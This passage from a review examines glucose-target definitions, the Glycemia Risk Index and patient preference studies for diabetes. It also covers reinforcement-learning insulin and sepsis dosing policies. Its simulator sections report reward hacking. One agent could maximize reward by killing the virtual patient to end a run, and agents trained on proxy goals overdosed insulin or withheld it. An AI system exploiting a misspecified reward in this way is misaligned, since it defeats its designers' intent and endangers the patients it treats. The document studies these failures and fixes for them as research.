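| Most adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes | Over 70% at 70–180 | Under 4% below 70; under 1% below 54 | Under 25% above 180; under 5% above 250 |
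| Older or high-risk people | Over 50% at 70–180 | Under 1% below 70 | Under 10% above 250 |
| Pregnant women with type 1 diabetes | Over 70% at 63–140 | Under 4% below 63; under 1% below 54 | Under 25% above 140 |

Battelino and colleagues acknowledged that no long-term trial had shown how these measures relate to health outcomes, and relied on correlations with complications and with HbA1c. In data from 545 adults with type 1 diabetes, 70% time in range corresponded to an HbA1c of about 7%, which was already the usual goal, and 50% corresponded to about 8%. For people under 25 with an HbA1c goal of 7.5%, the panel set the time-in-range goal at about 60%. The new goals therefore largely restate the old HbA1c goals in different units. The conversion is also imprecise, since the 95% interval for HbA1c in a person with 70% time in range ran from 5.6% to 8.3%. The panel gave no calculation for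 its limits of 4% and 1% on time with low glucose.

In setting the numbers for type 1 diabetes, the panel also considered what people could achieve with existing hybrid closed-loop therapy. Engineers have since used the same numbers as design goals, as Ozaslan and colleagues did for their pregnancy controller. A controller that reaches 70% has therefore matched earlier devices, but that is weaker evidence than it may seem that 70% is enough.

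The panel had no direct evidence on time in range for older and high-risk people, so it based its goals on their higher risk of severe hypoglycemia. These goals require 4.8 fewer hours a day in range than the standard goals and lower the daily limit on low glucose by 43 minutes, a ratio of nearly seven to one. The panel did not present this ratio as a rule for trading time in range against time with low glucose, but a clinic that adopts both goals accepts roughly that trade.

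In pregnancy, high glucose can harm the baby within months. Swedish data and the CONCEPTT trial linked an extra 5–7 percentage points of time in range in the second and third trimesters to fewer oversized babies and fewer admissions to newborn intensive care. Glucose is also naturally lower in pregnancy, and the panel lowered the whole target range. It kept the goal of 70% time in range, although only a third of women reached it even in the last weeks of pregnancy. For pregnant women with type 2 or gestational diabetes, the panel judged the evidence too limited to set any percentage goals.

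Nine companies that sell sensors, pumps or diabetes drugs helped pay for the 2019 meeting, and many panel members disclosed financial ties to such companies. These companies gain when sensor measures become standard, but it is less clear whether they would gain from a stricter or looser limit on lows.

The 2019 goals are still in use. The German-language guideline *Diabetes technology (Update 2026)* (2026) repeats the goals of 70% and 50%, and Diabetes Canada's *Glycemic Management of Type 1 Diabetes Key Messages for Healthcare Providers* (2026) still uses the 70–180 range for most people with type 1 diabetes.

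### The Glycemia Risk Index

The consensus goals provide no way to compare a patient who has too many highs with one who has too many lows. Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia*, tried to derive weights for low and high glucose from clinicians' judgments. They collected 14-day glucose traces from 225 adults on insulin, a quarter of whom used hybrid closed-loop systems. They recruited 330 clinicians from six continents who each reviewed at least 20 traces a month.

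Each clinician ranked 15 traces in groups of five, from best to worst, without instructions about what should count as good, according to Sutter Health's *New diabetes summary score*. Each trace received 22 rankings. The researchers averaged these and converted the averages to percentiles, with 0 for the best trace and 100 for the worst.

They next looked for a formula that would predict the percentile from seven standard measures. They dropped average glucose and the coefficient of variation, which overlapped heavily with the other measures. They also dropped time in range, because it is simply whatever remains after subtracting the time spent high and low. That left the time spent in four bands. A regression on the four bands showed that a minute at 54–69 mg/dL counted 0.8 times as much as a minute below 54, and a minute at 181–250 counted half as much as a minute above 250. A second regression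 gave the low side as a whole a weight of 3.0 and the high side 1.6. Multiplying these out gives:

GRI = 3.0 × (% below 54) + 2.4 × (% at 54–69) + 1.6 × (% above 250) + 0.8 × (% at 181–250)

The score is capped at 100, and lower is better. One minute at 65 mg/dL counts as much as three minutes at 200. Kovatchev's risk function, which many engineers use, assigns the two readings nearly equal risk (10.4 at 65 mg/dL and 11.6 at 200), so the clinicians gave mild lows considerably more weight than that formula does.

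The clinicians' weights for lows of different depth are harder to interpret. Time below 54 counts only 25% more than time at 54–69, although the 2017 panel considered the lower range an emergency and the higher one a warning. At least half the traces had almost no time below 54, so the regression had little data on the most dangerous readings, which may explain the small difference.

Two hypothetical patients, each with 70% time in range, show how the score works:

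| Glucose (mg/dL) | Weight | Patient A: time | Patient A: points | Patient B: time | Patient B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 54 | 3.0 | 0% | 0 | 2% | 6.0 |
| 54–69 | 2.4 | 1% | 2.4 | 6% | 14.4 |
| 181–250 | 0.8 | 22% | 17.6 | 18% | 14.4 |
| Above 250 | 1.6 | 7% | 11.2 | 4% | 6.4 |
| Total | | | 31.2 | | 41.2 |

Patient A exceeds both consensus limits on high glucose, and Patient B exceeds both limits on low glucose. The index ranks B as worse, in line with the 2019 panel's advice to reduce lows first. This order reverses only if lows get less than about 44% of the weight that the clinicians gave them.

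The size of the gap is less meaningful. The formula's typical error is about 9 percentile points, so clinicians comparing two real traces with these figures could easily have preferred B's. Because the score predicts a percentile, a gap of 10 points means that roughly a tenth of the sample falls between the two patients, not that B faces a third more danger.

The index can also be similar or worse when time in range is higher. Klonoff and colleagues describe two people with type 1 diabetes who scored 76 and 75. The first spent 31% of the time in range and none below 70, while the second spent 55% in range and 15% below 70. Healio's *Glycemia Risk Index bests time in range in assessing hypoglycemia* (2023) reports a later study in which scores worsened even as time in range rose among adults who spent at least 4% of their time below range.

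Most of the index's advantage over time in range comes from counting lows separately. Time in range alone explained 82% of the variation in the clinicians' rankings, time in range and time below range together explained 89%, and the index explained 90%, so its four precise weights added very little. *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index*, an analysis of a trial in adults who inject insulin, found the index more sensitive than time in range to some effects of treatment, but concluded that time in range plus time in hypoglycemia often gives a good enough overview.

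A close fit to the rankings shows that experienced clinicians share a pattern of judgment and that a short formula can reproduce it, but not that the judgment is correct. Clinicians might well overestimate the harm of half an hour at 65, because a severe low is sudden and easy to blame on a dose, while eye damage develops over decades and has no single cause. The formula would then include the same error. Michael Kohn, one of the index's developers, said in Healio's *Glycemia Risk Index provides new tool for assessing glycemic control* (2022) that it takes "a leap of faith" to assume that the rankings represent patients' real risks.

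Klonoff and colleagues suggest using the index to develop algorithms for automated insulin dosing. In the earlier dose example, time in range rated 1.5 units (185 or 105 mg/dL) and 2.3 units (145 or 65 mg/dL) equally. The index would favor the smaller dose because it penalizes 65 three times as heavily as 185. But it penalizes 53 and 30 equally, so minimizing the index alone would not reward a controller for keeping glucose from falling from 53 to 30. The index also ignores the time of day, so a low at 3 a.m. in someone who lives alone counts the same as one at lunch with colleagues.

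### What patients and parents would trade

Clinicians do not have to live with the alarms, so their rankings are a poor source for estimating the burden of being woken. Researchers can estimate such burdens with a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two or more options that differ in several features. Researchers then fit a statistical model to find the feature weights that best explain the choices.

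Suppose a survey offered two pump settings. One gives 60 minutes a day below 70, four hours above 180, and one night alarm a week. The other gives 20 minutes below 70, six hours above 180, and no night alarms. If the fitted model subtracts 0.03 points per minute low, 0.01 per minute high and 0.6 for the weekly alarm, the first setting scores −4.8 and the second −4.2. A minute low counts as much as three minutes high, as in the clinicians' index for mild lows and highs. The two settings tie on glucose alone, so the second scores higher only because it has no night alarms, and a score computed only from glucose could not reflect that preference.

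Published experiments have asked about other decisions. *Parent Preferences for Delaying Insulin Dependence in Children at Risk* surveyed 1,501 parents, 600 of whom had a child with type 1 diabetes. The parents imagined that their child would need insulin within six months to two years, and chose between monitoring alone and monitoring with a treatment that would delay the need for insulin. Across eight questions with varying features, 98% chose a treatment at least once and 58% chose one every time. Because that 58% accepted every trade offered, their answers don't show which trades they would refuse. A survey about low and high glucose would need options bad enough for most people to refuse some of them.

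Experience with the disease may also change the answers. Among parents of a child with type 1 diabetes, 49% always chose a treatment, compared with 63% of the other parents. Parents who had experience with the disease may have been more realistic about the burden of treatment or less frightened of insulin. The two groups also differed in age and employment, so the gap may have other causes. Whatever the cause, a designer who wants to base weights on parents' preferences has to decide which parents to ask.

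Averages can also hide disagreement within a group. In *Personalized diabetes management*, Mühlbacher, Sadler and Juhnke (2021) studied which features of a care program matter to people with type 2 diabetes. They used latent class analysis, which sorts respondents into groups with different preferences. For insulin dosing, sorting users this way would be more useful than a single average. If half of users hate night alarms and half barely notice them, a pump set for the average user suits neither group, and an adjustable target would serve both better.

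### The argument over 70 to 140

The upper limit of 180 is well above the levels that people without diabetes usually have. diaTribe's *Time in Tight Range* equates 70–140 with the normal range, and some clinicians and researchers want it to become a treatment goal. They argue that lowering glucose from 175 to 120 does not improve time in the standard range, and that better devices now make the lower level realistic. *Time in Tight Glucose Range in Type 1 Diabetes* found that 13,461 users of the MiniMed 780G system spent an average of 48% of their time between 70 and 140, and proposed a goal of 50%.

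Users who consistently kept the recommended settings, a target of 100 mg/dL and an active insulin time of two hours, averaged 56%. Active insulin time is how long the pump's calculations treat insulin as active after a dose. A shorter time permits larger doses, as with the insulin-on-board estimate in zone MPC. The settings may not have caused the whole difference, because people who keep to them may also be more careful about meals.

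Opponents worry about the effort. diaTribe lists burnout, stress, and unequal access to devices and care teams among the concerns. A person who has worked hard to reach 75% on the standard range could see 45% on the new report, with no change in their health. The two measures also correlate closely, so a clinic may learn little from adding the second.

More time in the tight range has not always come with more low glucose, the obvious danger of a tighter goal. In *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, a study of children and adolescents who started using an AID system, time between 70 and 140 rose from 32.7% to about 50%, while time below 70 fell from 2.0% to 1.6% after six months. This result is encouraging about the device but is weaker evidence for the tighter goal, because the children changed their treatment rather than moving from a looser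 goal to a tighter one on the same pump.

The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about how the measure should be used. If years spent between 140 and 180 mg/dL damage the eyes and kidneys, the extra effort to avoid that range may be worthwhile, but a correlation with average glucose can't show whether such damage occurs. Current evidence supports reporting the measure to people who want it, but not asking everyone to reach 50%, which requires much stronger evidence.

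Using it as a controller's only objective would be worse than either. In the dose example, with its forecast error of 40, a dose of 1.6 units leads to a glucose of 180 or 100, and a dose of 3 units leads to 110 or 30. On the standard range, the smaller dose scores 100% and the larger one 50%. On the tight range, both score 50%, and no dose can score higher, because the two possible outcomes are 80 apart and the range is only 70 wide. The controller would therefore rate the two doses equally, even though the larger one could kill the patient. With a forecast error of 20, any dose from 2.0 to 2.6 units keeps both outcomes between 70 and 140. A tighter range therefore needs both better forecasts and a separate limit on lows.

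## Simulator experiments with misspecified goals

Each insulin dose changes the glucose level from which the next one starts, so a small error in a controller's goal can have a large effect over weeks. Researchers study these longer-term effects by giving harmful goals to controllers that treat virtual patients.

### The simulator and the learning agent

The UVA/Padova simulator, named after the universities of Virginia and Padua, is a set of equations for how glucose enters the blood from the liver and gut and how insulin lowers it. Thirteen numbers describe a virtual patient's state at any moment, but a controller normally receives only noisy sensor readings and a record of its own doses. The FDA accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal trials.

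Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, used an open-source version of the simulator with ten simulated children, ten adolescents and ten adults, who need between 16 and 68 units of insulin a day. Their controllers learned to dose by reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. The agent gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect as much reward as it can. The reward serves the same purpose as the objective function in MPC, but the agent isn't given a model of the body.

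The agent maximizes a sum in which later rewards count for less:

total = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

Fox and colleagues set the discount factor, γ, to 0.99. With a step every five minutes, a reward an hour away counts for 89% of its value and a reward a day away for less than 6%. Damage that builds up over years can therefore influence the agent only if the designer includes it in the reward for the present reading.

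Training from scratch took 16.5 years of simulated data per patient, and many of the early doses were dangerous, which is enough to rule out training this way on a person.

### A reward that favored ending the run

The reward at each step was the negative of the Magni risk, which is lowest near 139 mg/dL. Since that risk is never below zero, the agent could lose points but never gain them. A run ended when glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL, which stopped the losses. Fox and colleagues recognized that an agent could therefore score best by reaching a lethal glucose level as quickly as possible.

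A hypothetical example shows when killing the patient would give the agent a lower total penalty. Suppose a fatal overdose takes two hours, with an average risk of 200 over the 24 readings, for a total of 4,800 points. A well-controlled patient with an average risk of 8 adds 2,304 points a day, so without discounting, the overdose gives a lower total in any run longer than about two days. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an endless future at a risk of 8 totals only 800 points, while the overdose totals about 4,300. The overdose then gives a lower total only if the patient's average risk would otherwise be above 43, which corresponds to a steady glucose of about 370 mg/dL. An untrained agent could easily leave a patient in that state, so the incentive to kill is strongest at the start of training.

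To close the loophole, Fox and colleagues subtracted 100,000 points whenever a run ended at a dangerous glucose level. On six virtual patients, this cut the rate of catastrophic failure, defined as glucose below 5 mg/dL, from 4.2% to 0.2% of ten-day runs. The improvement doesn't prove that agents had been exploiting the loophole, because such a large penalty would also discourage ordinary mistakes that lead to lethal lows.

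When Fox and colleagues adapted an already trained agent to a new patient, they dropped the penalty and instead added 100 points to every reward. Adding a constant would change nothing if all runs had the same length, but these runs can end early, so the agent gains points for keeping the patient alive at any glucose between roughly 33 and 620 mg/dL. Switching to Kovatchev's risk function, which Sarkar's 2026 language-model controller uses in its reward, would not have fixed the problem. That function is also never negative, so if runs can end early, an agent rewarded with minus the risk can still score higher by ending them.

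Fox and colleagues also tried time in range and distance from a target as rewards, but the risk function led to less hypoglycemia. One advantage of time in range is that the agent earns a point for each reading in range, which gives it an incentive to keep the patient alive. But this reward treats all readings outside the range alike, as in the dose example.

The results reflect the chosen function closely. Fox and colleagues compared their agents with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers that they had tuned to minimize the same risk:

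| Controller | Median risk | In range | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID, meals unannounced | 8.86 | 71.7% | 2.0% | 24.7% |
| Learned, meals unannounced | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% |
| PID, meals announced | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.2% | 18.7% |
| Learned, meals announced | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% |

With meals announced, the learned controller roughly halved the risk, but time in range rose by less than one percentage point. The controller produced fewer low readings and more high ones, a trade-off set by how the Magni function weights the two. Someone more concerned about eye damage from high glucose than about mild lows might prefer the PID controller.

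Much of the safety came from choices outside the reward. The researchers interpreted half of the agent's possible outputs as "no insulin". When they removed that feature for one simulated child, catastrophic failures rose from 0% to 6.6%. Performance also fluctuated during training, so they had to choose which version of each agent to keep. Keeping the last version led to catastrophic failure in almost half of the test runs. Keeping the version with the lowest average risk on separate validation runs still led to failure in nearly a fifth. A version can have a low average risk and still fail catastrophically in a few runs. When the researchers first discarded every version that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL in validation, the failure rate dropped to 0.07%.

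The agents adapted from other patients failed catastrophically in 20 of 9,000 ten-day runs. A shorter test could also have missed this danger, since a subset of those runs totaling more than 12 simulated years had no failures.

### Glycemic risk as the proxy, cost as the true goal

Fox and colleagues noted that their reward did not penalize insulin use, so an agent might use too much. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied that omission in an experiment on reward hacking. They trained agents on a proxy reward and scored them on a different reward, which they designated as the true one. They also varied the size of the agents' neural networks to test whether more capable agents exploit a flawed goal more.

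In the glucose experiment, the proxy goal was to minimize a measure of glycemic risk, while the true goal was to minimize the patient's expected costs, including insulin and hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycemia more but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for low glucose at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and at those prices the larger networks' treatment was more expensive. The cost rose gradually with network size, but in a traffic simulation from the same study, behavior changed abruptly. Beyond a certain network size, the agent stopped its car from merging onto a highway, which raised average speed but left the car's passengers stuck.

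At these prices, one emergency visit costs as much as 4,219 units of insulin. An agent that gives five extra units a day uses that much in about 2.3 years, so the extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit in that time. The main Omnipod 5 study recorded about one severe low per 20 years of use, so for people like its participants, an agent with the cost goal would score better by saving the insulin and accepting the lows. If insulin cost half as much, the agent could give twice as much of it for each visit prevented, even with no change in the patient's body.

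Pan and colleagues justify the cost goal by pointing out that a poorer patient may choose the cheapest treatment over the safest. Some patients do ration insulin because of its price. But treating their budget as a constraint and health as the goal would be more accurate, because accepting more risk when they can't afford the alternative doesn't show that they value money above health.

### Cost as the proxy, health as the true goal

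In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reversed the roles by training their agent on a reward that prioritized saving money and scoring it on a standard measure of health risk.

They also proposed a formal definition of reward hacking, which starts from a baseline policy already in use. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations the baseline produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline. The correlation requirement excludes goals that nobody would have thought reasonable. For glucose control, the baseline was a policy trained to imitate a PID controller.

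Median health scores over five training runs, in thousands, were as follows. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Health score |
|---|---|
| Trained on cost alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for unusual doses | −74.8 or −73.4, depending on the formula |
| Baseline | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for unusual situations | −47.6 |
| Trained on health itself | −43.4 |

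Cost and health correlated under the baseline, but training on cost alone made the health score eight times worse. This is probably because Pan and colleagues counted the cost of insulin and of emergency visits for low glucose, but not of visits for ketoacidosis, so withholding insulin reduced both of the costs they counted. Including the cost of hospital stays for ketoacidosis would have made the goal less dangerous, even with cost as the only objective.

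Both penalties in the table keep the new policy close to the baseline, but they measure closeness differently. The common method, also standard in training language models, compares actions, which here are the doses the two policies would give in the same situation. By this measure, an agent that always gives slightly too little insulin is close to the baseline, because each dose resembles one the baseline might have given. But the shortfall accumulates, and glucose settles far outside the healthy range. Neither version of this penalty improved on the baseline.

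Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, which record how often each policy encounters each combination of situation and dose. Their preferred measure of the difference, χ², is the average of this ratio over everything the new policy encounters:

χ² = average of (new policy's frequency ÷ baseline's frequency) − 1

As a simplified example, suppose the only thing that matters is whether glucose is above 300 mg/dL, and the baseline's patients spend 1% of their time there. If the new policy's patients spend 2% there, χ² is about 0.01. If they spend 20% there, χ² is about 3.6. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

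true gain ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the baseline, and each gain is in standard deviations of its own reward. With a correlation of 0.8, the deduction is 0.06 at 2% and 1.15 at 20%. A policy that leaves patients above 300 for a fifth of the day would need a very large saving before the formula guaranteed any benefit to health. To apply the idea in training, the researchers trained a second neural network to distinguish the two policies' records, and penalized the agent wherever its record looked unlike the baseline's.

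The penalized policy gained 25.0 thousand points over the baseline, or 86% of the gain from training on health itself. That is impressive for an agent whose reward still prioritized cost, but the published score comes from the penalty strength that gave the best health result, and a designer who could measure true health that well could train on it directly. The formula also requires the correlation r, which nobody can calculate without the true reward.

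### Calling a reward "true"

In one experiment, hacking the goal made the patient's glucose safer but raised the cost of treatment, while in the other it lowered the cost but left the patient neglected. Which result counts as a failure depends on the formula the researchers labeled as true, not on anything in the simulator.

Whether a policy counts as a failure depends on which goal is labeled the true one. If Pan and colleagues had trained an agent directly on their true goal, expected cost, it would probably have learned to save insulin, much like the policy that Laidlaw and colleagues present as a disaster. Expected cost was itself a proxy for what a poor patient wants, and it left out ketoacidosis. The health measure is also a proxy, since it depends on a risk function whose weights someone chose and omits sleep, fear and the burden of treatment.

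Even so, the two goals aren't equally good. Almost anyone would reject the policy trained on cost alone, including most people who worry about money, while many would gladly pay for the extra insulin in the other experiment. That judgment doesn't come from the simulations, though. These studies provide good evidence that optimizing one quantity can badly damage another that normally correlates with it, but no evidence about which quantity a patient should want.

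### Repairing a reward with comparisons

A penalty for departing from a baseline policy works only if the baseline is good. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) considered a weaker baseline policy trained on only a handful of demonstrations from a PID controller. Staying close to that policy also means copying its faults, so they corrected the reward instead.

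The method first trains an agent on the flawed reward. An evaluator then compares pairs of treatment records, one from that agent and one from the baseline, and picks the better one in each pair. A neural network learns a correction to add to the original reward, the agent trains again on the corrected version, and the cycle repeats.

The correction should make the corrected reward agree with the evaluator's choices. It should stay near zero on pairs of records that the original reward already ranked correctly, to preserve the parts that work. Where the original ranking was wrong, it should lower the worse record's score and leave the better one's score unchanged.

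Suppose the cost-based reward gives −2 to a cheap, neglectful week and −5 to a week of ordinary treatment, but the evaluator prefers the ordinary week. The method assumes that the chance of preferring one record to another is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), where d is the first record's score minus the second's. With the original scores, the chance of preferring the ordinary week is about 5%. Lowering the neglectful week's score to −8 raises that chance to about 95%. Raising the ordinary week's score to +1 would have the same effect, but it would teach the agent to copy ordinary treatment, including its mistakes.

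After two rounds of glucose comparisons, this method outperformed every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch. Each round used 1,521 comparisons, mostly between records almost a week long. That is a lot of work but not impossible, since clinicians' rankings for the Glycemia Risk Index amount to 9,900 pairwise comparisons. However, those clinicians judged a fixed set of traces, while here the agent produces new records after every round, so the panel would have to reconvene.

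A program generated the preferences in the experiment from the true reward, with some random error. No clinician took part, because expert judgments would have cost too much. The results therefore show that the method can recover a goal that someone has already written as a formula. Real evaluators may disagree with each other or share a bias. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested noisier preferences only in a toy gardening task, where performance fell once the noise was large enough to cut a judgment's chance of being right from 90% to 75%.

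When new agents trained on the repaired glucose reward for much longer than the agents used during the repair, their health scores eventually got worse, which did not happen with the repaired traffic and pandemic rewards. With longer training, the agents had apparently learned to exploit errors in the reward that the comparisons never exposed. A manufacturer that repaired a reward this way would need to repeat the comparisons before using it to train a stronger agent.

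### Constraints that hold with a stated probability

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, left the reward alone and restricted what a learning algorithm may do with it. The user defines a measure of harm, g, which is positive when a new policy is unacceptable, and a tolerance, δ. The designer must then supply an algorithm that seeks a high reward subject to

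probability that g ≤ 0 is at least 1 − δ

Setting δ, like setting the safety margin on a hard glucose constraint, means deciding how much risk to accept, but δ governs the choice of a whole dosing policy rather than each dose.

In the diabetes experiment, the algorithm adjusted the rule that sets a virtual patient's insulin dose before meals. Any increase in hypoglycemia compared with the existing rule counted as harm, so the algorithm could change the rule only if the data gave enough confidence that hypoglycemia would not increase.

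A simplified calculation shows how the decision depends on the amount of data. Suppose a new rule appears to reduce time below 70 by 5 minutes a day, and the daily estimates have a standard deviation of 40 minutes. After 90 days, the one-sided 95% confidence bound still allows an increase of up to 2 minutes a day, so the algorithm keeps the old rule. After 180 days with the same average, the bound is a slight reduction, and the algorithm can switch. The real problem is harder because the patient was using the old rule on those days, so the algorithm has to estimate what would have happened under the new one.

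Across 200 simulated trials, a standard algorithm often chose rules that increased hypoglycemia, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The constrained algorithm never did, and it could improve on the original rule with three to six months of data. Unlike the failures in the cost experiments, the standard algorithm's failures came from acting on estimates based on too little data, so better reward weights would not have fixed them.

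The guarantee covers average hypoglycemia under the new rule, not any particular night. With δ at 5%, a company that used the method once for each of 1,000 patients could expect as many as 50 of them to receive a rule that made their lows more frequent. The guarantee is also relative to the old rule, so a patient who already has too many lows may keep having them. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not address harms the user did not define. In the diabetes experiment, for example, the measure of harm counted only lows, so a rule that let glucose run high could still satisfy it.

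### What simulated patients leave out

A guarantee based on past data also assumes that the patient stays the same. Fox and colleagues warn that their simulator may not capture how the body's control of glucose changes over time, or the full variation between patients. The simulator does not distinguish virtual patients by sex or ethnicity, so a good average result can't show that a controller suits everyone.

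Even modest variation within the simulator affected safety. On seven difficult virtual patients, agents that trained repeatedly on one fixed sequence of meals and sensor noise failed catastrophically in 2.05% of runs, compared with 0.15% for agents that trained on varied sequences. Agents transferred from one virtual patient to another had no catastrophic failures at first, but after about 100 days of adapting they failed in 0.5% of runs, possibly because they had learned to dose too aggressively. In the 2026 simulations by Licini, Sonzogni and colleagues, differences between patients and late notice of exercise also affected safety.

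Some omissions make the simulator too pessimistic. Nearly every real patient would eat something to treat a low, but Fox's virtual patients never did, so the catastrophic failure rates overstate how many people would die. The omission also hides the burden of treating lows. A controller whose user stays out of danger only by drinking juice every night could look acceptable in real glucose data while making that person's life miserable.

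Other omissions make the simulator too optimistic. Fox and colleagues compare their agents' 60–80% time in range with the 52% found in a study of real people. In the same simulator, a textbook routine of steady basal insulin and calculated meal doses reached 71% without any learning. Most of the apparent advantage over real people therefore comes from the simulation. The textbook routine received the exact carbohydrate content of every meal and never missed a dose. Real users sometimes miscount carbohydrates and forget doses, and their mistakes may change once a new controller alters the consequences.

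## Dosing policies learned from patient records

Hospital and CGM records show how patients responded to the doses they received, including mistaken ones. An algorithm can learn a dosing policy from these records without experimenting on anyone. But the records cover only the doses that doctors and patients chose, and those choices depended partly on how ill the patient was.

### Learning from past treatment

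Researchers divide each patient's record into time steps of, for example, four hours. Each step has a state (the patient's condition), an action (the dose) and a reward. The algorithm estimates how much total reward follows each dose in each state, and its policy is to pick the dose with the highest estimate. This is reinforcement learning as in the simulator experiments, except that the algorithm can never try a dose to see what happens.

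The estimates are least reliable for doses that doctors rarely gave. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis, an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of those patients aggressively and many had died, so the algorithm had many examples of death after aggressive treatment and almost none of such patients being left untreated.

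The actions available to a policy also affect what it learns to choose. When the only decision was whether to put a patient on a ventilator, the learned policy chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did, because no other treatment was available for patients who needed more care. The excess disappeared once the policy could also choose fluids and drugs.

### Grading a policy on patients it never treated

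Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform, using records of patients treated under an old one. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. A patient's weight is the product, over all steps, of

chance that the new policy picks the recorded dose ÷ chance that doctors picked it

If the new policy always gives one particular dose in each state, any patient who ever received a different dose has a weight of zero. If doctors choose the policy's dose half the time, one patient in eight still matches the policy after three decisions, and one in 8,192 after 13.

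The few patients who match can also have very unequal weights. Suppose ten match. Nine have a weight of 2 each because their treatment was common, and one has a weight of 32 because that patient's treatment was unusual. If the nine all survive, estimated survival is 100% when the tenth also survives, but 36% (18 ÷ 50) when the tenth dies.

Real data can be almost this sparse. Of 3,855 test patients in the sepsis study, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were not typical. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

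Researchers can instead build a model of how patients respond and run the new policy in it. The resulting estimates are steadier but can be far too optimistic. For example, Gottesman and colleagues estimated a policy's value at about 70 on a scale where 50 would mean that every patient survived.

### Confounding by severity

Having more patients would not fix a second problem, which is that doctors treat sicker people more aggressively. Suppose a drug prevents deaths in both mild and severe illness, but doctors give it mostly to severe cases:

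| Illness | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Severe | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| All patients | 165 of 500 (33%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

An algorithm that ignores severity would estimate that the drug nearly doubles the death rate. Swapping the two column headings reverses the error. The drug then causes deaths in both groups but appears to cut the death rate almost in half, because doctors give it mostly to mild cases.

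Comparing similar patients solves this only if the records capture everything that influenced the doctors' treatment decisions. A nurse's remark that a patient looks sicker than expected from their measurements may never reach the database. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) warns that an evaluation that leaves out severity could favor never treating anyone. One of the estimators that Gottesman and colleagues tested ranked that policy first, because the only patients whose treatment matched it were well enough to need no fluids or blood-pressure drugs.

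### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that learned doses of both from 17,083 intensive care admissions. It used 48 variables in four-hour steps over up to 72 hours per patient, and grouped patients' conditions into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not, with no intermediate rewards.

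The researchers built 500 versions of the AI policy from different groupings of patient states and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. They then tested it on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, with death in hospital as the outcome because 90-day survival was unavailable. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

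If those values translated directly into survival, the policy would cut deaths by well over half. New treatments for the disease had repeatedly failed, so an effect that large is a reason to doubt the estimate. The finding about matching doses is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses. They found similar U-shaped curves for a learned policy, a random policy and a policy of never treating. Very sick patients often die, and they receive unusually large doses, which are far from what almost any policy recommends.

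In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that giving no drugs had scored better than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the weighting scores a no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that their own policy did not benefit in this way because it gave more vasopressors than doctors did. Their explanation is right, but it also shows that any policy's score, including the AI policy's, depends on which patients happened to receive treatment that matched it. Testing at other hospitals doesn't remove the problem if doctors there also treat sicker patients more aggressively.

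The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues argued that a system rewarded only for survival cannot learn how the drugs relate to blood pressure. Their reconstruction of the system recommended no treatment for hours while one patient's blood pressure was below the usual minimum. The developers objected that the reconstruction was a different model, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and that a single case proves little. More persuasively, they warned against "making the numbers look good", because treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation have sometimes worsened survival in trials.

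The four-hour steps caused a problem that changing the reward could not fix. A patient's blood pressure might collapse and then recover after a vasopressor, all within one step. The summary of that step could then show normal pressure and a vasopressor dose, and the system might learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that four hours was coarse and said the system was far from ready for closed-loop use.

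### Changing the sepsis reward

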